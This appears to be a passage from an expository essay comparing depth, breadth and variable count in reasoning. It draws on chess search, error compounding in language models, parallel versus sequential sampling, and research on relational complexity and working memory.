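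Programs can search deeper by skipping positions that cannot affect their choice of move. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then considers another and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop the second move without looking at any other replies, because one good reply is enough to rule it out. This technique, *alpha-beta pruning*, saves the most work when the program looks at the best moves first. In that ideal case it examines only about 2 × 35^(*d*/2) positions, so a thousandfold speed-up lets it search 3.9 half-moves deeper instead of 1.9.

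| Positions examined | Half-moves ahead, exhaustive search | Half-moves ahead, ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| A billion | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| A trillion | 7.8 | 15.2 |

A chess player who thinks twice as fast can look a fifth of a half-move further ahead with exhaustive search, or two fifths with ideal pruning. At 10,000 times human speed, the gains are 2.6 and 5.2 half-moves.

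Search depth is a different quantity from *D*. To search *d* half-moves ahead, a program follows each line of play to its end and passes the results back, so its longest chain grows only in proportion to *d*. Its work, however, grows 35 times with each half-move. Exhaustive search is therefore expensive because of the number of lines, and a thousand processors would extend it about as far as one processor a thousand times as fast. (Alpha-beta is harder to share out, because what the program can skip depends on what it has already found.)

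Searching deeper makes a chess program stronger. Around 1980 the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other at different search depths. Each additional half-move of depth added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about three points out of four against the shallower version. Researchers long disputed whether the gains shrink as searches get deeper, partly because measuring a small difference in strength takes many games. In *A New Self-Play Experiment*, Heinz (2000) played the program Fritz 6 against itself and reported, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, that the gains shrink.

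Another way to study the question is to have a chess program search a position to increasing depths and record how often each extra half-move changes its choice of move. Guid and Bratko (2007) did this with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. How quickly the returns diminished depended on how far ahead one side was, how well the program evaluated the positions at the end of its search, and, to some extent, the phase of the game and the pieces left. The value of an extra half-move therefore depends partly on how well the program evaluates positions, which is a separate skill from searching deeply.

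### Whether experts look further ahead

People cannot search millions of positions, and psychologists have disagreed about whether skilled players look further ahead than novices or just see better moves. Chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from the moves how far a player looked, while most laboratory tasks are too simple to require looking far. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2023, chose a game of intermediate complexity, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which uses the same game, puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶.

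Van Opheusden's group fitted a model to people's moves. The model scores a position by its features, such as three pieces in a line with a gap beside them. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, extending the most promising sequence first, until it stops and picks a move. One parameter sets how long it searches. Others set how much each feature counts, how readily the model discards weak-looking moves and how often it overlooks a feature.

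The researchers could separate depth from other sources of skill because each weakness leads to different mistakes. A player who stops looking ahead too early will block an immediate threat but miss one that takes three more moves to develop. A player who overlooks features will miss both kinds of threat at random. A player who gives a feature the wrong weight will repeat the same misjudgement in similar positions. With enough moves from one person, the fitting procedure can find the mixture of weaknesses that best accounts for them.

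The group found that planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a much larger set of games played on mobile phones. The model also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked on the board, which makes it more plausible that it describes something they were doing. Experts could also remember and reconstruct positions more accurately.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* adapts the model to represent an expert. By the model's estimate, people with hours of experience at the game extended their search tree an average of 636 times, which corresponds to looking about five pieces ahead. An exhaustive search of the same size would not complete the third move. From an empty board, one extension covers all 36 first moves, another 36 cover the 1,260 possible pairs of moves, and the remaining 599 would cover fewer than half of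 the third moves. The experts got further by judging which lines to follow. The paper's model of people who are new to a game, the "Intuitive Gamer", both searches less deeply and scores positions more simply.

All of these depths are inferred from a model, and would change if the model were wrong about how people score positions. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* addresses this by training neural networks on a very large set of human moves in the same game, to estimate how much of people's behaviour any model could predict and so find where this one needs refining.

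Another approach is to set puzzles that people can solve only by planning a certain distance ahead. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people had to trace a path with a finger on a phone screen, collecting every "gem" without crossing the same point twice. Players could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan between two and eight gems ahead. Apart from the occasional lucky guess, a player who solves such a puzzle has planned at least that far ahead. This gives a minimum depth without a model of the player.

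### One wrong step

A reasoner with plenty of time can still fail to complete a long chain of steps, because any step might be wrong. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no mistake gets corrected, then a chain of *n* steps is right with probability *p*^*n*. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and 90 per cent of the time if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the length of chain that a reasoner completes with a given probability *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*.

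| Reliability of each step | Chance of getting 100 steps right | Longest chain with about an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate per step allows a chain ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues think such tests can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

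Extra speed alone doesn't change these figures, but a faster mind could use the saved time for checking. If a check catches nine mistakes in ten and adds none of its own, the error rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chain can grow to 693 steps for perhaps twice the effort per step. Mathematicians rely on this when they build on proofs much longer than anyone could get right in one attempt. But the calculation assumes that checks fail independently of the original mistakes, and someone who misunderstood a step once may well misunderstand it again.

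Sinha and colleagues tested how far language models could get through a long but very easy task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because this required no planning or outside knowledge, any failure would be a failure to execute steps the model already had instructions for. The experiment was partly a reply to researchers who had taken failures on long puzzles as evidence that these models cannot reason.

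The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and answered without any written working. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes over 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

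The simple formula was too optimistic, because accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of errors. Even when the record had no errors, most models were less accurate on the hundredth turn than on the first, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, showed almost none of this decline. But all the models, including the largest, did worse on the next turn when the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

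Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every previous answer in the record was wrong. They also managed far more steps in a single turn. The researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models could not add up more than six. GPT-5, which did write it out, reached 2,176, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were leading models in 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Asking for several answers and taking the most common one, which adds computation in parallel instead of in sequence, made little difference.

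Adding up 2,176 numbers is long but not deep in the sense of *D*, because adding them in pairs would take only twelve rounds. Sinha and colleagues accept that a model could in theory do this part of the experiment in parallel, and that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. Their result is best read as a measure of reliability over many steps. The same is true of other measures of AI ability based on the length of the tasks a system can complete.

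### Why language models write out their reasoning

The way language models are built partly explains why written working helps them. Nearly all of them use a kind of neural network called a *transformer*, which produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but it can start only after the layer below has finished. The longest chain of operations used to choose a single token is therefore proportional to the number of layers. Its length is the same whether the model is asked "What is two plus two?" or asked for the state of a Rule 110 cell after a thousand rows.

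William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, have worked out what such a network can and cannot compute. As Liu and colleagues summarise these results, it has been proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at every size, with the number of gates growing only as a power of the size. Liu and colleagues also say that such networks are "provably incapable" of predicting cellular automata and many colliding bodies, or of answering mathematical questions in general. But those proofs assume, without proof, that some problems in P need long chains of steps. The proof for mathematical questions also relies on Liu and colleagues' own hypothesis that these questions are among those problems. The theorems are also about problems of unlimited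 size, so they can't be used to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

Writing out the reasoning removes the fixed limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a result from the last layer can go back in at the first. If the network has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the longest chain can pass through about 100,000 layers instead of 100. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how much the model writes. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the question's length, the model can do little more than it could without writing. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

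Such a theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Circuits of fixed depth can add up a list of numbers, so nothing in the theory prevents a transformer from doing so without written working. Yet on the adding task, the models that Sinha and colleagues tested failed after six. What the models had learned limited them well before their depth did.

More rounds of computation don't always add depth either. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it over hundreds or thousands of rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside such a model is limited to TC⁰, the whole model is too, however many rounds it runs. A language model's written steps can do more because it can store an intermediate result in the text and use it later, as a person multiplying 47 by 36 can write down 47 × 30 = 1,410 before working out the rest. But the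 written tokens are the only way to pass results from the top of the network back to the bottom, and the next step can use a wrong number as easily as a right one.

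## Breadth: how many alternatives are considered side by side

A chain of reasoning fails if any of its steps is wrong, whereas a set of separate attempts at a problem succeeds if any of them is right. This is the main advantage of breadth, or considering alternatives side by side. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call *coverage*, is therefore

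1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and 500 have a 99 per cent chance.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
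| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An idea that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many attempts to find. If each attempt has probability *p* of finding the idea, attempts beyond several times 1/*p* add almost nothing, because an earlier one has almost certainly succeeded.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but people with the same training often fail together. A hundred doctors who learned from the same textbook will all miss a disease that the book leaves out. Suppose each doctor has a 2 per cent chance of solving any case in one half of a pile, and none of them can solve any case in the other half. Each doctor solves 1 per cent of the pile on average, and applying the formula to that average gives 99 per cent for 500 doctors. They would actually solve 50 per cent,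 and adding more doctors would not raise that figure.

Even when no problem is hopeless, some are much harder than others. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a paper on how language models use extra computation, notes that once repeated attempts have solved the easy problems, solving each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. Under the formula, this can happen when equal numbers of problems have success rates of one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, because each tenfold increase in attempts brings only one more group within reach.

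### Recognising the right answer

When measuring coverage, a problem counts as solved if any of the attempts is right, but someone still has to pick out the right answer. This is easy with a combination lock, because the right combination opens it, and much harder with a list of diagnoses.

One method is to take the most common answer. This fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30 per cent of attempts reach the right answer and 40 per cent make the same error, adding more attempts makes the method more likely to choose the error.

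Another method is to check each answer, but the rarer the right answer is, the better the check has to be. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't change that proportion. If the checker accepts only one in a thousand wrong answers, the proportion rises to 91 per cent. But if only one attempt in a million is right, even this better checker accepts about a thousand wrong answers for every right one.

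The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a guess at each step has a one in ten chance of being right. A complete attempt then succeeds once in ten billion tries. Someone who can check each guess before moving on needs about ten guesses per step, or a hundred in all.

Language models can sometimes recognise a right answer that they rarely produce. *HeavySkill* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model made 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions, and a model then read the attempts and reasoned about them before giving a final answer. This was more accurate than majority voting, and it produced the right answer to many questions that fewer than half of the attempts had got right. When more than half were right, the final answer was right over 98 per cent of the time. Some of the gain may come from solving the problem afresh, since comparing the attempts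 involves further reasoning. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models with their extended reasoning switched off. Extra parallel attempts brought no further benefit, and the best method it compared was to have the model summarise several attempts and choose the most consistent answer.

### One fast mind or many slower ones

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace argues that a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group. This argument is close to a proof if the group consists of copies of one mind. A mind that runs ten times as fast can spend a tenth of its time on each of ten copies' work, carry any messages between them, and complete the same steps in the same time as the group. It needs enough memory to hold ten unfinished lines of thought separately, and the work must not require it to be in ten places at once.

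The reverse doesn't hold, because a group can't divide up steps that depend on one another, such as the four inferences of the low-sodium diagnosis. Grace's counterexample was a group whose members bring different knowledge and approaches, which one mind doesn't gain just by being faster. But she didn't treat variety as an advantage of groups in general, and a thousand copies of one person would lack it. So the comparison depends on which minds are in the group as well as how many.

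Memory can also make it harder for one person to try ten approaches in turn. Remembering the earlier ones can save her from repeating a mistake, but it can keep her thinking about the problem in a way that has already failed. Ten people working separately don't have this problem. A language model can avoid it too, because it can start each attempt with no record of the others. One fast machine making a hundred such attempts in turn gets the same spread of answers as a hundred machines making one each.

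Large groups also seem to get less from each extra member. In the discussion below Grace's post, one participant used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. The estimate is weak, because he had not published the data and had guessed the growth in scientists from the growth in journals. He blamed scientists' limited capacity to read and recognise each other's work, which is the problem of picking out the right answer on the scale of a whole profession. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Coverage would level off for that reason too, because a discovery such as general relativity can only be made once.

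### How many options to examine

A reasoner with limited time must choose between looking briefly at many options and looking closely at a few. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) works out the best policy for a simple version of this choice. "Depth" here means how much the reasoner learns about each option, not the length of a chain of reasoning.

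In their model, each option has a hidden success rate, and the reasoner can take a fixed number of samples, *C*, each of which is a success or a failure. She must divide the samples among the options before seeing any results, and then she picks the option that looks best. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, an option with *n* successes in *L* samples has an estimated success rate of (*n* + 1)/(*L* + 2).

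Suppose she has 100 samples. If she tries 100 options once each, about fifty will succeed, and she can't tell which of them is best. Each of those has an estimated success rate of 2/3, so she can expect that rate from whichever one she picks. If she uses all 100 samples on one option, she will know its success rate precisely, but that rate will be only 1/2 on average. Their formula gives the following values for these and other ways of dividing the samples evenly.

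| Options sampled | Samples of each | Expected success rate of the option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 67% |
| 50 | 2 | 75% |
| 20 | 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 87% |
| 5 | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 66% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |

With up to five samples, divided evenly among the options tried, it is best to try a different option each time. With more, the best number of options soon falls well below the number of samples and grows roughly as the square root of that number. The switch comes at about three samples when most options are good, and at about ten when most are bad. It comes much later when good options are extremely rare, because the main difficulty is then finding one at all.

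Moreno-Bote and colleagues also let the reasoner sample in several waves and use the results of each wave to choose which options to keep. The best plans started with many options and narrowed them down, but the square-root rule, which uses no feedback, yielded at most 9 per cent less reward than these plans.

*Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022) tested the model with a game about buying apricots. Players received between 2 and 32 coins, each of which bought one apricot from a supplier of their choice. After spending all their coins, they learned which apricots were good, then chose one supplier for an order of 100 more. With two or three coins, people tried nearly as many suppliers as they had coins. With 32 coins, they tried about 0.4 suppliers per coin. The change was gradual, whereas the model predicts a sharp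 switch. However, averaging over people who switch sharply at different points could produce the same smooth curve.

The number of suppliers people tried grew roughly as the budget *C* to the power 3/4. The square-root law describes large budgets. Over the smaller budgets in the game, the best exponents were 0.88 when most suppliers were bad, 0.73 in the neutral case and 0.61 when most were good. People's averages were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.69, so they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

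Outside such games, people who face many alternatives quickly narrow them to around two to five, according to research cited in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models of Multialternative Decision Making*. Narrowing the options this way may be a sensible use of a small capacity. By the square-root law, a mind with 10,000 times the capacity should consider only about a hundred times as many options and examine each a hundred times as thoroughly.

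When planning several moves ahead, it seems best to consider even fewer options. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning in large decision trees under limited resources* extends the problem to trees of successive choices, where depth does mean looking further ahead. Under a very wide range of conditions, the best policy was to follow only two branches at each choice and look as far ahead as possible. Following more branches was better mostly when capacity was small or good outcomes were rare.

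### Many attempts or one long chain in language models

Researchers can compare breadth with depth directly in language models, because they can limit how much text a model writes and choose how to divide it between attempts. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, a method that has a model write several separate chains of reasoning and selects the most common answer. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues (2024), studied repeated sampling as a way of using more computation. Neither method shows whether the same computation would have helped more in a single chain.

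Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for the single chain in *Let Me Think!*. They gave models two separate networks of points, a starting point in one, and two possible destinations, only one of which was connected to the start. The route ran through a series of junctions, each with a short path and a long path onwards and another path to a dead end. They trained one small transformer on examples of shortest routes and another on records of a complete search, including the wrong turns.

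The model trained on shortest routes couldn't tell which path to take, so it guessed. It had three options at the start and four at each later junction, so its chance of finding the shortest route through *d* junctions was 1/(3 × 4^(*d*−1)), or one in 48 for three junctions and one in 768 for five. The researchers sampled many attempts on the three-junction task and used any route that proved valid. Accuracy rose as the coverage formula predicts. With these odds, an even chance of finding the shortest route takes about 33 attempts for three junctions, 530 for five and 545,000 for ten. The model trained on complete searches solved the five-junction task perfectly in one longer chain.

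Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved a more general result about transformers on this kind of problem, assuming an unproved conjecture in complexity theory. A single chain can solve the problem if its length can grow as a fixed power of the network's size. If the chains have a fixed length, a majority vote over them does barely better than a coin toss on large networks, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the network's size. Every short chain has the same limitation, so a vote cannot correct it. But they chose this task because it needs many dependent steps. They also found that once a chain was long enough, extra attempts helped more than extra length for the same amount of computation.

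Results on ordinary test questions are mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each model made three, six or nine attempts, either separately, with the answer chosen by vote, or in sequence, with each attempt building on the ones before. Both methods were allowed the same total amount of text. Working in sequence scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one. The widest gap was for the largest Qwen3 model, which scored 76.7 per cent in sequence and 30 per cent by voting.

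By contrast, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that parallel attempts beat a longer chain by around 22 per cent with a total budget of 16,000 tokens. The researchers lengthened the chain by prompting the model to wait and think more whenever it was about to finish, which sometimes made its answers worse. *ParaThinker* (2025) also found no benefit from very long single chains. When the limit on a chain rose from 16,000 tokens to 128,000, average accuracy fell from 48.0 to 47.2 per cent. A model trained to write several lines of reasoning in parallel and then combine them did better at every budget tested.

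The length of the chains probably explains much of the disagreement. Sharma and Chopra allowed each attempt only 4,096 tokens, which may not be enough to finish a hard competition problem. A model working in sequence could continue from where it had stopped, while each separate attempt had to start again. With 16,000 tokens or more, a model has usually had room to finish, so a fresh attempt may help more than extending the old one. The studies also used different models and different ways of lengthening a chain, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It fits the finding in *Parallel-Probe* (2026) that accuracy at a given budget varies substantially with how the budget is split between the number of chains and their length.

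How much breadth helps also depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues note that majority voting, which barely helped with their running totals, is highly competitive in mathematics. A mathematics problem may have several possible approaches, while adding up numbers leaves little room for them. In *UniT* (2026), a model's images kept improving over ten successive revisions, whereas picking the best of several independent images stopped helping after a few.

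The same amount of text can also take different amounts of computation. In a standard transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for a chain grows roughly with the square of its length. Ten short chains therefore take less computation than one chain ten times as long, and they finish sooner if there are enough machines to run them at the same time.

### What more attempts can find

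With breadth alone, every answer comes from one of the separate attempts. If the chance *p* that a single attempt produces an idea is zero, a billion attempts won't produce it. Combining parts of several attempts can produce an answer that none of them contained, but this adds depth, because it is a further step of reasoning that depends on their results.

This limit may be hard to see from outside. Suppose a mathematician has a one in a million chance of thinking of a certain proof each time she tries the problem. She could work on it all her life without success. A mind that made ten million attempts of the same quality at once, and could recognise a valid proof, would almost certainly find it in an afternoon. The mathematician could have had the same idea by luck, but anyone who saw only the finished proof might conclude that its author had a kind of insight that people lack.

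## Variable count: how many factors can be related at once

A reasoner can consider ten diagnoses side by side and still judge each one separately, but she has to judge factors together when they change each other's meaning, as the urine reading, the fluid volume and the diuretic do in the low-sodium case.

Variable count is the number of factors a person has to *relate* in one step. People often confuse it with the number of facts a person *holds* in mind or the number of factors they *consult* before deciding. The doctor holds many facts, such as the man's age, his blood pressure and his forty years of smoking. With a twenty-item checklist, she consults twenty factors, but if each simply adds a point to a score, she never has to think about more than one item and the score so far.

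A lamp is wired to five switches and lights when an odd number of them are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the others, seeing four of them doesn't help someone predict whether the lamp is lit, because that still depends on the fifth. A checklist that assigns points to each switch is useless here, because no switch on its own changes the chance that the lamp is lit.

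Yet anyone who can see all five switches can work out the answer easily. She starts with the word "even", goes along the row, and changes the word to "odd" or back again each time she meets a switch that is on. At every step she relates only the current word and the next switch, so she never relates five factors at once, even though the answer depends jointly on all five. To find out how many factors someone relates in one step, we therefore need to know her method as well as the number of factors the answer depends on.

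### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed a measure that takes the method into account. The *relational complexity* of a step is the number of interacting variables a person must represent in parallel to carry it out. A task is as complex as its most complex step, assuming the person uses the least demanding strategy available to humans. Counting peas into a box takes many steps, but its complexity is low because each step involves few variables.

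Their main example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, it is a *binary* relation between money and restaurant, since the restaurant itself counts as a variable. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, the relation is *ternary*. If hunger makes you extravagant too, but only when you aren't really poor, it is *quaternary*. With five levels of each factor, the number of cases to cover goes from 5 to 25 to 125. The doctor's interpretation of the urine test is also quaternary, since it relates the reading, the fluid volume, the diuretic and the diagnosis.

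Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that adults have a soft limit of about one quaternary relation (a relation between four variables) at a time. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives lower limits for children, of two variables for most two-year-olds and three for most five-year-olds. These limits apply to deliberate reasoning. Vision has a higher capacity, but it is specialised for visual input, and we can't reprogram it for other problems by thinking.

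The limit would explain why some short sentences are so hard to understand. In "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time. The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. Another example is a question from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday, but most people find it frustratingly hard to work out.

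Numbering the days from Sunday turns the same puzzle into *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is easy. Sweller argued that the two versions must have the same relational complexity, which would mean that complexity doesn't explain why the version with days is harder. Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied to him and other critics in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. They argued that anyone who knows algebra has already learned to split the equation into steps, none of them more than ternary. With the days, the solver has to invent the steps, which requires first representing the structure of the whole puzzle. They attributed the load to this planning rather than to any of the steps.

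The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone had a more serious objection. If people can always reduce a task's complexity by splitting it up or by treating several things as one, then researchers can explain away any failed prediction by supposing they did. The reply was that people have to consider interacting factors together, which limits how far they can split a task, and that researchers should establish how people do a task before predicting how hard they will find it. Establishing the method first is good advice, but the point about interaction isn't enough to answer him, because the five switches interact as completely as any factors can, and people still take them one at a time.

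### Reading interactions from a graph

Halford, Rosemary Baker and two other colleagues tried to find a task that people couldn't easily split. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), they asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose people rate carrot cake 7 when fresh and 3 when frozen, and chocolate cake 6 when fresh and 5 when frozen. Freezing lowers the rating of carrot cake by four points and chocolate cake by only one, so there is a two-way interaction of 4 − 1 = 3 between freezing and flavour. If the same calculation gives 1 instead of 3 for cakes without icing, there is a three-way interaction between freezing, flavour and icing.

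The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting such data. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic, with a partial description for the participant to complete. Every factor had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars and a four-way interaction took sixteen.

A graph with more bars is harder to remember, whether or not the factors interact. To control for this, the researchers compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also took eight bars and about the same amount of text but required participants to relate fewer factors at once. They compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way interactions in the same way.

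Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) adds that confidence also fell, and that participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-way problems. The researchers concluded that humans can process about four variables at most. Halford told the university that we would be unable to understand the world if it had five dimensions.

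The experiment is good evidence that people find such graphs very hard to interpret, but weaker evidence of a fixed limit on reasoning, partly because the task is easy to split into steps. Calculating a four-way interaction from sixteen bars means finding eight differences between pairs of bars, then four differences between those, then two, then one, for a total of fifteen subtractions in four rounds. A five-way interaction needs 31 subtractions in five rounds. Anyone with a pencil and the height of each bar could do it, although most people would have trouble saying what the final number meant.

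This calculation is also another form of the lamp problem. It adds half the bars and subtracts the rest, depending on whether an odd or even number of a bar's factors take their second value. In the cake example, that is 7 − 3 − 6 + 5 = 3.

Lack of practice may also partly explain the failures on five-way interactions, which even researchers rarely meet, and 30 people is a small sample. The number four also depends on how one counts variables. The 1998 definition includes the outcome, so a two-way interaction relates three variables and a four-way interaction relates five. The 2005 experiment counted only the factors. Performance started to decline at four-way interactions, which are just beyond the proposed limit by the 1998 count but at the limit by the 2005 count, and it collapsed at five-way interactions. Both counts are consistent with a soft limit, but they put it at different levels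 of complexity.

Mathematicians can't picture a five-dimensional world, but they can prove theorems about spaces with any number of dimensions by giving each point a list of coordinates and working with the list. Whether that counts as understanding is a separate question from how many variables they relate in one step.

Other tasks with the same label show much smaller effects. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 220 students statements such as B < G, G > K and B < K and asked them to put the letters in order. Students averaged 9.66 out of 10 on problems with three letters, labelled ternary, and 9.52 on problems with four, labelled quaternary. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. By the argument in the 1998 reply to critics, though, people can put even eight items in order without relating more than three at once,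 because they can fit each new item into the list so far. The four-letter problems may therefore not have required students to relate four letters at once.

### Three to five chunks

Research on memory gives a similar number. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, concludes that young adults have a central memory store that holds three to five meaningful items. Each item is a *chunk*, a group of things that someone has learned to treat as one. For example, the letters F, B and I take up one place instead of three for someone who has heard of the FBI.

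The psychologist George Miller had earlier estimated the limit at about seven. Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that an experiment shows the true limit only if it stops people from grouping or rehearsing the items, since otherwise the researcher can't tell how large the chunks are. The dispute continues. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes an exchange in which Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan counted only pieces of knowledge, and that including the mental procedures that also take up attention would bring the total closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tests behind the higher figure gave people enough time to rehearse and group.

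*Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposed that the limit on items kept active in memory is related to the limit on relationships kept active in reasoning. Both limits come to about four, counted in chunks for memory and in variables for reasoning. This match alone is not strong evidence that the limits are related, because each number depends so much on what the researcher decides to count.

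An experiment on word lists gives a better reason to connect them. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of different lengths and tested them on one randomly chosen word. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. As the lists grew, people got worse at remembering which word went where, but not at remembering which words they had seen. If working memory fails this way in general, an overloaded doctor might remember that one result was high, one was normal and one was unknown, but mix up which was which. The doctor then couldn't relate the results to one another, because relating variables requires keeping each value attached to its variable.

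### Getting round the limit

People deal with far more than four factors by making chunks, splitting problems and writing things down.

*Planning Following Stroke* explains chunking with the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time. Someone thinking about how the three depend on each other is dealing with a ternary relation. A driver who glances at the speedometer has only one number to think about, which leaves room for other variables, such as the distance to the car in front. But the speedometer reading doesn't show how speed depends on distance and time, so to work out what would happen to her speed if the same journey took half as long, she has to think about all three again.

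Chunks can become very large with practice, but the number of digits someone can recite is a poor guide to how many things they can relate at once. *One Minute Every Moment* cites Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. If he had held it in working memory as seven chunks, each would have contained 90 digits. Readers objected that he never held the whole number at once. Memory competitors often imagine a route and place images along it, so that each image brings back the next from long-term memory.

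Splitting a problem means doing its parts one after another. To check whether 4/8 equals 12/24, you can relate all four numbers at once, or you can reduce each fraction to a half and compare the results. The second method never relates more than three numbers at once. But someone had to see how all four numbers are related to know that the method would work. Likewise, whoever first drew the doctor's flowchart had to see how its factors are related.

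Writing down intermediate results lets a person follow a longer chain of reasoning without losing her place, but she still has to work out how the facts fit together. A diagram can help with that by making the relation visible. Thirty pairs of numbers in a table show very little at a glance, but the same pairs plotted as points may form an obvious curve.

### Ideas with thirty parts

All of these methods depend on somebody finding a good way to divide up the problem. *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a draft forum post by the pseudonymous writer Raemon, suggests that people can invent a new concept only if they can hold all the concepts it is made from in their heads at once. Raemon puts the limit at four to seven chunks and guesses that a whiteboard might raise it to ten. If this is right, nobody could invent an idea with thirty parts without first finding a way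 to think of it as fewer parts.

The hypothesis explains why good explanations matter so much for progress. A concept made of five others takes up five places for a beginner. Once she is used to it, it takes up one, which leaves her room to combine it with new things. Raemon thinks this is one reason it was useful for Bell Labs to have specialists in different fields under one roof, where anyone could have an idea explained by the person who invented it.

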